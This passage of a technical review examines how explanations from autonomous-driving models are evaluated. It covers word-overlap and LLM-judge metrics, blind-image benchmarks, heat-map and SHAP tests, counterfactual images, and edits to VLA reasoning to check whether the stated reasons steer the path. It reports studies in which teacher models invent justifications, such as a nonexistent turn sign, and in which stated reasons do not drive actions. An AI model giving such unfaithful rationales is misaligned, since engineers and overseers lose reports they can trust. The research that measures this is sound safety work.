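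Some of the labels are also wrong. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. For *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024), researchers removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations, which left 11,300 images, about half of the full dataset.

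*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of linked questions and answers. For example, the answer about a pedestrian's movements provides context for the question of what the car should do. One part uses 4,871 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. Annotators answered questions from templates that five experts had designed around how people make driving decisions, and software filled in some answers from existing labels. The annotators judged what would be sensible in the scene, without access to the driver's reasons.

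The other part of DriveLM comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Sima and colleagues had a rule-based program drive the simulated car and generated the answers from the simulator's records, including which of the program's rules had been triggered. These are the only references in the four datasets that draw on the mechanism behind the decision, but they describe the rule-based program. A neural network trained on them could learn to produce the same sentences while its path depends on other factors.

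The fourth dataset comes from Wayve, a British self-driving company. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had driving operators label notable events with short notes such as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, then expanded the notes into questions and answers for training. Marcu and colleagues describe the reasoning as coming directly from the drivers, who would know more about their own intentions than an outside observer, but the language model could have added to the notes as it rewrote them. For the test set, more than 20 in-house evaluators watched four-second clips and wrote two answers to each of 500 questions. They had to infer the driver's reasons from the video, as the BDD-X workers did.

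### Counting shared words

The oldest scores in common use count the words that two texts share. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, looks at sequences of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each length n it computes

pₙ = (n-word sequences in the model's sentence that also occur in the reference) / (all n-word sequences in the model's sentence)

and the usual version, BLEU-4, combines the four results:

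BLEU-4 = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

A further factor lowers the score of sentences that are shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the car brakes because the lorry in front has stopped" and the model writes "the car accelerates because the lorry in front has stopped". Nine of the ten words match. So do seven of the nine two-word sequences, five of the eight three-word sequences and four of the seven four-word sequences. The score is

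(9/10 · 7/9 · 5/8 · 4/7)^(1/4) = 0.25^(1/4) ≈ 0.71

on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model's sentence describes a car driving into a lorry. If the model had written "it slows down since a truck ahead is stationary", which means the same as the reference, it would have scored zero, because the two sentences have no word in common. For comparison, the best network in Kim and colleagues' experiments averaged about 0.07 for its explanations.

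METEOR also considers how much of the reference the model's sentence covers, and CIDEr gives less weight to words that are common throughout the dataset. Neither change solves the problem. In an example from Marcu and colleagues, a model answered "The traffic lights are showing red" where the reference was "The traffic lights are showing green", and scored 329 on CIDEr. Another model correctly answered that there were no cars driving in its direction, but scored 0.11 because the reference was "None".

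### Scoring with a language model

Many researchers now have a language model do the marking. Lingo-Judge, built by Marcu and colleagues, is a small model that takes a question, a human answer and the answer to be marked, and estimates the probability that the marked answer is correct. It does this for both human reference answers and keeps the higher probability. It was trained on examples that people had labelled correct or incorrect. On examples it had not been trained on, Lingo-Judge matched the human verdict 95% of the time, and it gave the red-for-green answer a probability of 0.05.

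Marcu and colleagues also compared average scores with average human ratings for 17 sets of answers, 15 from models and two from groups of people. Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.95 for Lingo-Judge, 0.94 for the general-purpose model GPT-4, and 0.84 for BLEU. BLEU ranked whole systems much as people did even though it can score a reversed manoeuvre at 0.71, so for all three measures, agreement on rankings is weak evidence that any single answer is scored correctly.

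Lingo-Judge's scores also depend on the style of the answers. People rated 18% of the answers from a model called FUYU as correct, but Lingo-Judge rated 45% as correct, apparently because FUYU wrote long answers unlike those in the training examples. GPT-4 made a different mistake by crediting an answer for correctly identifying a traffic light, even though the answer named the wrong colour.

Neither scorer receives the video, so both depend on what the reference answer mentions. In one example, the question was whether any vehicle had stopped at the zebra crossing, and the reference answer was that there was no zebra crossing. The model answered that no vehicles had stopped at the zebra crossing. Lingo-Judge gave this answer a 0.93 probability of being correct, even though it implied that there was a crossing.

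### Answers without images

If a score measures how well an explanation describes the road, it should fall sharply when the model gets no images. Marcu and colleagues trained a language model on their questions and answers without any images, and Lingo-Judge marked 39% of its test answers as correct. Their best model with video scored 61%, and people scored 97%. A model could therefore get a large part of that 61% without any view of the traffic.

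Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 1,261 questions about 200 frames from DriveLM. They put the questions to 12 vision-language models with clean images, with 15 kinds of degraded images (such as fog, darkness, water on the lens and failed cameras), and with entirely black images. GPT-3.5 marked the answers out of 100 using detailed rubrics that rewarded both correct answers and coherent explanations. People answered some of the multiple-choice questions for comparison.

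| Who answered, and what about | Clean images | Degraded images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, movement of other road users | 47.7 | 38.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, movement of other road users and important objects | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| People, the car's own behaviour | 69.5 | 54.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, the car's own behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
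| Qwen2-VL 72B, planning | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, prediction | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |

People gave no written explanations, which lowered their scores under the rubrics, so their scores are best compared with each other across image conditions. They did much worse with degraded images. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored about the same with clear images, foggy images or no images. Its fluent writing doesn't fully account for this, because the pattern held when Xie and colleagues counted only correct choices on the multiple-choice perception questions. GPT-4o got 59.0% right with images and 59.5% without, where random choice would give about 33%.

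The questions contain clues to their answers. They name the camera and give an object's position in the picture, and vehicles in the same part of the front view often behave the same way. General knowledge helps too, since "keep a safe distance" is good advice in almost any traffic. Guessing was even easier with the original DriveLM data, where going straight was the correct answer to about 79% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but one of the weaker models, LLaVA-1.5, still answered "Going ahead" under every kind of degradation.

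Not every model kept its scores without images. Qwen2-VL's prediction score fell almost to zero, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. GPT-4o's equal averages don't show that it ignored the images it received. It could have used the images when it had them and relied on the clues when it didn't, getting different questions right each time. The finding is mainly about the scores, which were nearly the same whether or not GPT-4o's answers could be based on the scene.

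Models also rarely mentioned problems with the image unless the question did. When Xie and colleagues named the problem in the question, such as by asking about important objects "in the snowy day", accuracy fell for most models, and some answers stated that the image was too poor to judge. These answers lowered the models' scores, even though they are more useful to a safety engineer than a confident guess.

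Scores also depended on what information the scorer had. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave an answer 86 out of 100 when it had only the reference, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object. Word-overlap metrics were less reliable than GPT-3.5's scores. A model trained on DriveLM came first by a wide margin on ROUGE-L, another overlap metric, but fell behind GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL when GPT-3.5 scored the answers. Xie and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly learned the template of the expected answers from its training.

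The models in DriveBench date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are limited evidence of how well current models see. The weakness in the scoring applies to newer models too, because any benchmark whose questions give away part of the answer will overstate what a model has seen. Repeating the test with black images can measure by how much.

### Reasons written with the outcome in view

Developers increasingly have a large model write the reasons that a driving model learns from. They often give this "teacher" the path the car actually took, so that its reasons match the action. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, tested how this affects the reasons.

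The comparison used 100 difficult scenes in which the car braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. For each scene, the teacher, the language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote two explanations from the same 12 images, the same facts about the car's motion and the same instructions, which told it to work out a decision from the scene. The only difference was that for one explanation it also received ten coordinates giving the car's recorded path over the next five seconds.

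Two people then rated all 200 explanations independently. They did not know which version they were reading and did not see the future path. They gave each text 0, 1 or 2 points for being grounded in the scene, inventing nothing, being specific and being causally coherent. A zero for invention meant the text contained a made-up object, event or traffic control that mattered to the decision. Later they compared the two explanations of each scene side by side.

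| | Path hidden | Path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that found a serious invention | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Side-by-side comparisons won (15.5% were ties) | 60.5% | 24.0% |

The explanations written when the teacher could see the path also scored lower on all four qualities. In one, the teacher justified a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. Huang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which knowing the outcome biases the reasoning towards justifying it. The two versions differed only in the path coordinates, which is good evidence that the coordinates caused the difference. The experiment covered one teacher, two raters and scenes selected for difficulty, so the rates may not apply to ordinary driving. Even without the path, the rate of serious invention was high, at 29%.

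Huang and colleagues call their combined rating "causal faithfulness", but the raters saw only the scene and the text. They could judge whether the reasons were true of the scene and supported the manoeuvre, but they could not check what had determined the teacher's decision.

The study concerns reasons written by a machine, and nobody has run the same experiment on the people who wrote BDD-X. They were in a similar position, though, because they knew what the driver had done before they explained it. NVIDIA's engineers had found a related fault in earlier datasets, where annotators cited events that happened after the decision. A reference explanation written with hindsight may describe the scene accurately, but it justifies a known result, and a model trained on such explanations learns to write justifications too.

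Huang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write a plan from the scene before choosing among six possible paths. Before training, it chose the recorded path in 56.6% of test scenes, and its reasons scored 0.43 out of 1 on an automatic version of the faithfulness rating. Rewarding only correct choices raised accuracy to 76.4%, but the rating only to 0.44. Training it instead to imitate the teacher's written plans raised the rating to 0.93, but accuracy only to 68.2%. The model's reasons and its driving decisions can thus improve almost independently of each other.

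The 0.93 should be interpreted with some caution, because the model that rated the reasons was also the teacher model that wrote the plans. Huang and colleagues report that its ratings agree strongly with those of human annotators, but it may still rate texts that resemble its own more highly.

### What agreement can establish

Close agreement with a human reference is good evidence that an explanation is readable, which is one aspect of plausibility. If the scorer checks facts as well as wording, agreement is also evidence of two other aspects, that the model named the right objects and that it gave a reason people would accept for the manoeuvre.

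Agreement with a human-written explanation doesn't show that the stated reason caused the action. If a car brakes only because of the van ahead, the explanation "slowing for the pedestrian" still gets full marks when the human reference also mentions the pedestrian. If a car wrongly brakes for a shadow, a faithful explanation will score badly because no annotator would have given that reason. Training a model to match the human references could therefore make its explanations less faithful.

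In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the scores depended little on the link between explanation and decision. One explanation generator had no constraint tying it to the parts of the image that the driving network attended to, a second was trained to attend to similar parts, and a third used the driving network's attention directly. Human judges rated 64.0%, 66.0% and 62.4% of their explanations correct, respectively. With 250 explanations from each, the best and worst generators differed by nine correct explanations, and the one with the most direct link scored lowest. To find out whether a reason affects the action, researchers have to intervene, for example by editing the text and checking whether the planned path changes.

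Reference scores are quick to compute and catch gross errors. People took several days to rate the 17 sets of answers in the LingoQA study. Lingo-Judge can score a full test run in about ten seconds and BLEU in a tenth of a second, so developers can check every new version of a model during training and notice from a sudden drop that something has broken. Scores for single answers are also useful if the scorer can reliably pick out the bad ones. If a traffic light is green in a model's answer but red in every reference, engineers have found a fault without needing to know how the model works. The fault may be in the model's perception or only in its text, but either way they have a specific scene to investigate. These checks only work on scenes for which someone has written a reference. Without human text, developers can still disturb the camera image and compare the model's new reason with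 its original one.

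## Testing heat maps, feature rankings and causal graphs

Engineers can check a heat map or a ranking of inputs without a human-written reference by testing the prediction it implies. If the marked pixels determined a car's decision to stop, removing them should change the decision, and removing other pixels should change it less. To interpret the result, engineers need to know how the method calculated its scores.

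### How the methods compute their scores

Grad-CAM makes heat maps for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern appears in the image. The user picks one output to explain, such as the network's score for "stop". Software then computes the gradient of that score, meaning how much the score would rise if each number in the grids rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each grid to get a weight wₖ for filter k, and combines the grids:

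heat at a location = max(0, Σ wₖ · Aₖ), summed over all filters k

Here Aₖ is the value of filter k's grid at that location. Finally, the software stretches the result to the size of the image. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so the map may not predict what happens when a whole pedestrian disappears.

An attention map comes from weights that the network itself uses. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a network that steers from the images of a front camera. It divides each image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations and describes each location with 64 numbers. An additional layer gives every location i a score sᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

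αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all locations j

The network multiplies each location's 64 numbers by that location's weight before it computes the steering, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. A high weight is harder to interpret, because later layers may not use the information from that location.

SHAP scores each input by how much the output changes when that input becomes known. Suppose a model predicts how many metres a car's planned path will shift in bad conditions. It predicts 2 metres when it knows nothing about the scene, 5 when it knows only that the scene is dark, 3 when it knows only that it is raining, and 10 when it knows both. If darkness becomes known first, it adds 3 metres and rain then adds 5. In the opposite order, rain adds 1 and darkness adds 7. SHAP averages over the orders:

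darkness: (3 + 7) / 2 = 5

rain: (5 + 1) / 2 = 3

The scores add up to 8 metres, the full difference between 10 and 2. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to compute one by one, so software samples some of them or, for models made of decision trees, uses an exact shortcut called TreeSHAP.

### Deletion, insertion and randomisation

In a deletion test, a researcher removes image regions in the order in which the explanation ranks them. Suppose a detector is 90% confident that it sees a pedestrian, and its confidence falls as follows:

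| Share of the image removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked regions first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The usual summary is the area under each curve, which is 0.26 for the ranked order and 0.51 for the random one. A smaller area is better because it means the explanation ranked the influential regions near the top. In an insertion test, the researcher instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a good explanation makes the confidence rise quickly.

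Both tests intervene on the network, so they test faithfulness. However, a street scene with a black rectangle is unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network's confidence may fall because the rectangle is unfamiliar, not because the pixels under it mattered. Comparing the result with random removal only partly solves this, since the two removal orders leave holes of different shapes.

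Some tests check whether the marked region contains the relevant object, for example by measuring what share of the heat falls inside a pedestrian's outline. These tests assess only plausibility. If a network brakes for a bridge's shadow, an accurate map would mark the shadow and score zero.

A randomisation test scrambles the network's learned numbers and draws the map again. It can expose maps that pass the outline check for the wrong reason. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *OCTET* that a method which merely traces edges will mark cars, signs and pedestrians whatever the network has learned. Its map could pass the outline check by putting most of its heat on the pedestrian, yet look the same after the numbers are scrambled.

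### Attention that does not affect the steering

Kim and Canny applied a form of deletion to their own attention maps. They expected some of the attention to be irrelevant, because an attention layer has to pick out everything that might matter before later layers process it. For instance, their network might attend to roadside bushes because road signs often stand there.

To find such regions, they scattered 500 points over the attention maps, more densely where attention was high, and grouped the points into blobs with a clustering algorithm. They then blacked out the pixels of one blob at a time, ran the network again, and removed the blobs that made no difference from the final map. By this test, 62% of the blobs were spurious on one set of recordings and 58% on another. The recordings were mostly of daytime highway driving in clear weather, so the rates may differ in city traffic.

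The attention layer did not noticeably change how well the network steered. On the first set of recordings, its average error on new footage was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 degrees for a similar network without attention. Good steering therefore does not show that the attention map is accurate. The unfiltered map looked plausible, but more than half of the regions it marked had no detectable influence.

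The filtered map can also be wrong. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car in its lane, blacking out either one changes nothing, so the filter removes both. Kim and Canny also describe a blob's effect in two ways, as a change in the network's output and as a fall in its accuracy. By the second definition, a patch of glare that makes the network steer wrongly might count as spurious because the steering improves without it, even though a safety engineer would want that patch to stay on the map.

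Some attention maps are too diffuse to be worth filtering. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet produced vague maps that marked too much and did not make the network easier to interpret.

### Which laser points a detector needs

A laser scanner produces a cloud of points in space instead of an image, and detectors for such data often include steps that gradients cannot pass through. This makes Grad-CAM and similar methods difficult or impossible to use. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) therefore makes its heat maps entirely by removing points, which requires no access to the detector's internals.

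They divided space into cubes with 20-centimetre edges and deleted the contents of randomly chosen cubes, 3,000 times for each scene. Distant objects consist of fewer points, so the method deletes less from them. After each deletion it measures how well the detector still finds the original object, using a similarity score S. This score is zero if the detector misses the object or gives it another class, and otherwise depends on the detector's confidence and on the position, size and orientation of the box it draws. The importance of a point is then

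importance = average of S over all runs in which the point was present

A point on the licence plate might average 0.6 and a point on a door 0.3, which would mean the detector does better when the plate is visible. Processing one scene takes about 50 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which is far too slow for use while driving but fast enough for an engineer studying a failure.

PointPillars, the detector that Schinagl and colleagues examined most closely, relied heavily on licence plates because they reflect the laser strongly. For pedestrians, it relied most on the outline of the head and shoulders. The maps also suggested reasons for errors. In one scene, the detector mistook a rubbish container for a car, and the map highlighted the container's top rear edge, which the detector had apparently treated as a roof rail. In another, it mistook a trailer for a car because of the licence plate.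 A second detector, SECOND, relied much less on plates. When the researchers retrained PointPillars without data on reflection strength, it relied more on the edges of cars, and the maps showed this change, as they should if they reflect what the detector uses.

Schinagl and colleagues then ran a deletion test, removing points only from inside the detected boxes. Most points in a scene have nothing to do with any car, so random removal from the whole scene would have been too easy to beat. Performance fell faster than under random removal when they deleted the most important points first, and more slowly when they deleted the least important first. This is useful evidence, but the method also scores points by removing them, which gives it an advantage in this test. The usual objection that deletion creates strange inputs carries less weight here, because neighbouring laser points often go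 missing together in real traffic when one object hides another.

The detector, PointPillars, sometimes still reported an object after every point inside the object's box had been removed. The maps showed that PointPillars had learned to use the gap that a car leaves in the surrounding ground points when it blocks the laser. A test that compares the map with the object's outline would have penalised the map for marking the ground, even though the detector relied on the ground.

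### Counterfactual driving images

A heat map can mark a traffic light without showing whether its colour affected the network's decision. *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, tests this with counterfactual images, which are scenes altered so that the network decides differently. If changing only the light from red to green would have made the car drive on, the red light was decisive.

Finding such an image is harder than it sounds. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples. In both cases, a program searches for a small change that flips the decision, and with images it will usually find an invisible pattern of noise that means nothing to a person. To avoid this, Jacob and colleagues search only among images that a second network, trained to draw realistic street scenes, can produce.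 The program looks for the scene that minimises

(penalty while the decision differs from the target) + λ · (distance from the original scene)

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. The layout stays fixed, so the method can recolour a traffic light but cannot move a car.

The decision network in these experiments classifies a single image as "move forward" or "stop". It doesn't drive a car. Jacob and colleagues flipped its decision in over 99.5% of cases, and some of the resulting images revealed faults. When they allowed only the traffic light to change, turning it green was enough to make the network choose "move forward" even with a stopped car blocking the way. When they allowed only buildings to change, green or red gleams on the facades could flip the decision.

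A high success rate means only that the images flip the decision. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a more general method that flipped 81.8% of decisions on the same kind of driving images but altered most of each picture, so a viewer cannot learn much from the result.

Jacob and colleagues also tried their method on three networks trained to judge whether a face looks young. The first network saw only the top third of each image, the second only the middle and the third only the bottom. The explanations changed hats and hair most for the first network, noses, glasses and eyes most for the second, and necks and clothing most for the third. This is a real test of faithfulness because the researchers knew which parts of the image each network could use. However, they ran it on portraits, where far fewer things can affect the decision than in a street scene.

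OCTET, by an overlapping team at the same laboratory, represents a scene as up to 40 objects and can move, add or remove them, so it can show that a network would have chosen "stop" if the car ahead had been closer. Zemni and colleagues tested whether such counterfactuals help people understand a network. They trained a network to decide whether the car may turn right and deliberately built in a flaw, so that cars on the left also affected the decision. Twenty participants studied example images with the network's decisions and the counterfactuals, and another 20 studied the same examples without the counterfactuals. Both groups then predicted the network's decisions on new images.

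| | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Participants who mentioned "left" when describing the network | 65% | 0% |

The difference in predictions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028), and participants could not have spotted the flaw merely because the images looked convincing. But the groups were small and the control group had no explanation, so the study doesn't show that counterfactual images work better than heat maps. A third of the participants who saw the counterfactual images still missed the flaw.

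In the *ACTER* (2024) user study, by contrast, counterfactual explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures. Participants saw a simulated car crash on a highway, together with explanations of which earlier actions would have avoided it. This task was harder than the one in the OCTET study, because a crash follows from a sequence of actions and participants had to find a remedy as well as a cause. Counterfactuals may help people notice a repeated pattern in single decisions without helping them repair a driving policy.

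OCTET changes whole objects, which suits the way people describe traffic but does not in itself make an explanation more faithful. Suppose a detector responds to the shadow beside a parked van and to one corner of the van. Software that converts its pixel map into objects would colour in the entire van and leave out the shadow, producing a cleaner picture that might persuade more people. Jacob and colleagues found the gleams on the facades because their method treats buildings as a region it can change. A method limited to vehicles and pedestrians would have missed them, however convincing its images were.

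### Readable intermediate outputs

Some driving networks produce intermediate outputs that people can read, such as an overhead map of lanes, free space and the expected positions of other road users, or a camera image with the drivable area marked. Engineers can use these outputs to find perception errors, but the outputs don't necessarily show why the car took a particular path.

Whether a readable output is the reason for a decision depends on how the system's parts connect. In one design, the planner receives only the readable output. Kim and Canny describe an earlier system of this kind, DeepDriving, in which a network estimated a few quantities, such as lane curvature and the distance to the car in front, and a simple controller computed the steering from them. Anything that influenced the steering had to pass through those quantities. By Kim and Canny's account, the intermediate step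 worsened control accuracy by 40% or more, and the short list of quantities limited what the system could explain.

In the other design, the network computes a large set of internal numbers from the images and uses them to produce the map and the path separately. The map could therefore show the cyclist correctly even though the planner does not use the numbers that represent the cyclist, or it could miss the cyclist while the planner steers around them. Training rewards the map for matching the real scene and the path for matching good driving, but neither reward makes the path depend on the map.

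Engineers can test the dependence by changing the internal numbers until the cyclist disappears from the map, then checking whether the path changes. But this edit may also alter something else that the planner uses. The test is easier in the first design, where engineers can edit the readable output directly. It is still worth doing there, because a planner may receive a cyclist's position and give it no weight.

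Zemni and colleagues applied OCTET to the earlier step from image to map, asking what would have to change in the image for a network to mark a different area as drivable. Their images suggest that the network treats a lane beyond a broken white line as drivable, but not one beyond a double yellow line. Engineers can learn from this what the network's map depends on, but what a planner would do with the map remains untested.

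### SHAP and a causal graph on the same failures

Priyadershi and colleagues, whose rubric for safety evidence favours causal graphs over rankings, compared the two on one of NVIDIA's VLAs. They took 1,996 recorded driving clips and disturbed the camera images with brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor, each at several strengths. This produced 39 disturbed versions of every clip, or 79,840 rows of data including the clean versions. The main outcome was trajectory deviation, the distance between the paths planned with and without the disturbance. They fitted their models on 80% of the clips, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for ten random splits. They left out Grad-CAM because it does not fit this model's architecture.

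SHAP explained a separate statistical model, not the VLA itself. This model predicted the trajectory deviation from facts about each row, such as the shape of the path and the severity of the disturbance. It accounted for only about 12% of the variation in deviation on clips it had not seen. The SHAP ranking therefore describes a weak predictor and gives little evidence of why the VLA changed its path.

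Priyadershi and colleagues then looked at silent failures, in which the end of the planned path moved by more than a metre while the VLA's written reasoning stayed the same. SHAP placed the disturbance that was actually present among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the matched cases. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a random ranking would do the same. With 20 inputs, for instance, a random ranking would do so a quarter of the time. The test was also easier than explaining a failure on the road, because the inputs included the severity of each disturbance, which a car's log would not contain.

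For the causal graph, two standard algorithms searched the data for directed links between variables. One of them keeps a link only if a statistical test finds a dependence that is unlikely to be a coincidence. The graphs had 6.7 links on average, and six links appeared in all ten repetitions, so the procedure was at least stable. In every repetition, brightness, darkness and noise had a path to trajectory deviation, while fog, motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor had none.

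The strict threshold explains only one of the omissions. When Priyadershi and colleagues relaxed it from 1% to the more usual 5%, fog entered the graph, but the other three disturbances were still missing even at 10%. Each of those three is absent from at least 92% of the rows, so its column is almost all zeros, and the researchers say the test lacked the power to detect effects in data laid out this way.

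The plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips did better, finding all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues treat it as a correlational screen that outperformed a weak causal model, but it also had a causal advantage. They had applied the disturbances themselves, to the same clips, so no confounder could account for the difference. The comparison would be much less reliable on ordinary driving logs.

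Working backwards from effect to cause went worse. The researchers trained a model to identify the root cause from signals further down the chain, without telling it which disturbance they had applied. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always named the most common cause (30.8%).

One failure shows how each method can go wrong. The car was approaching a stop signal at low speed when the disturbance changed the brightness of the images. Its planned path shifted by 32.37 metres, more than twice the 14.76-metre threshold for the worst quarter of cases. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and four of its top five inputs described the shape of the path, which is a symptom of the failure. Such inputs can rank highly because they help predict a large deviation, and SHAP does not give more weight to inputs that changed first. The causal model's records listed brightness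 as the trigger, but the anomaly it had learned to detect also pointed to a symptom.

The written reasoning did not change either, because the researchers counted a failure as silent only if the reasoning stayed the same. They also examined all 19,461 disturbed rows in the worst quarter and found that the reasoning changed in 48.4% of them.

In the brightness case, the fitted graph had the form the rubric requires, but its diagnosis was wrong. A SHAP ranking with brightness in first place would have directed an engineer to the right cause, but its form would still have failed the rubric. An assessor therefore has to check the form and content of the evidence separately. When checking the content, missing links matter as much as the links drawn. A safety case that took its triggering conditions from this graph would omit rain, although comparing clean and disturbed clips shows that rain changes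 the planned path.

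## Testing whether stated reasoning steers the vehicle or robot

Engineers can test whether the reasoning a vision-language-action (VLA) model writes steers the car by editing that reasoning and having the model plan its path again. For example, they can change "stop for the pedestrian at the crossing" to "the road is clear, keep going" and leave the camera images as they were. If the new path still stops at the crossing, the sentence did not steer the car.

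Engineers can also test whether the reasoning responds to the scene by removing the pedestrian from the images and letting the model write a new reason and plan a new path. They need both this test and the one that edits the stated reason, because a reason can be accurate without affecting the path. For example, the model might detect the pedestrian with one internal calculation and use the result for both the sentence and the path. Editing the sentence would then leave the path unchanged, even though the original sentence correctly stated why the vehicle stopped.

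### Editing the words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran both experiments at KAIST in South Korea. They tested four driving VLAs that pass their reasoning to the planner in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasons and then continues the same sequence with codes for small movements, so the text directly precedes the path. Two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo-R1 and the newer Alpamayo-1.5, have a separate decoder that generates the path from the language network's internal state. Manalu and colleagues report that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested was trained only on examples, without the reinforcement learning described in NVIDIA's paper, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with both. The fourth model, ORION, gives its planner a compact internal summary instead of the text. The team excluded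 some other models, including OmniDrive, whose planner does not receive the reasoning, so editing it could not change the path.

They edited each model's own reasoning in five ways:

- Deletion: they removed the text.
- Filler: they replaced the text with meaningless characters of the same length.
- Mistake: they had a language model rewrite the decision wrongly, for instance as a nudge to the left instead of the right.
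- Negation: they used a fixed template to state the opposite decision, so that "stop" for a pedestrian became a statement that the path ahead was clear.
- Swap: they inserted a decision sentence from another scene.

Deleting the stated reasoning or replacing it with filler tests whether the path depends on having any text at all. To test whether the path depends on the content of the text, evaluators can insert a mistake, negate a statement or swap in different reasoning.

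A network's output can also shift slightly when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues made a paraphrase of each reason and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

Here D is the trajectory deviation, averaged over the points of the path. The original path is the one the model planned from its own unedited reasoning, so the formula measures change, not driving quality. Take one scene with invented numbers. The model has written that it will stop for a pedestrian, and the engineers negate the decision:

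| Distance from the original path | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the negation | 0.2 m | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| After the paraphrase | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |

The effect is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 metres. For scale, the team also blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. If blanking moves the path by 3.5 metres, the negation has 20% of that effect.

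AutoVLA and ORION planned paths for 799 scenes from DriveLM, and the two Alpamayo models for 349 real driving events from an NVIDIA dataset. AutoVLA also ran on the NVIDIA data. The team repeated each run with three random seeds and compared only paths with the same seed. The table gives the average effects in metres:

| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Cameras blanked |
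|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Whether normal text was present affected AutoVLA and ORION more than what the text said. ORION's path moved no further when the text gave the wrong decision than when a paraphrase kept the right one. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so the choice of scenes probably doesn't explain it.

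Alpamayo-1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning had practically no effect, but all three changes of meaning moved the path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. This suggests that the model can plan from images alone when the text is missing, but that contradictory text can partly redirect the path. Alpamayo-R1 responded to the mistake but barely to the swap or the negation, even though all three changed the decision.

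These percentages are not shares of the decision, because blanking every camera can ruin a path completely, while nudging left instead of right should move it by only a metre or two. They also don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text described. Even so, the effects are small for some of the decisions. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second kept going instead of stopping, the end of its six-second path would move by tens of metres. The largest average shift at the end of the path was 2.1 metres, for Alpamayo-1.5 after the mistake.

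### Removing the object that the model named

For the image experiment, Manalu and colleagues used scenes from the NVIDIA data in which the reasoning named a single physical object, such as a stopped truck. Software outlined the object in every camera view and frame, people corrected the outlines, and an image editor replaced the object with background. The team chose this editor, which also removed shadows, reflections and glare, after five people rated three editors for realism and completeness. It scored 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 for the next best. The team discarded scenes that still showed signs of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

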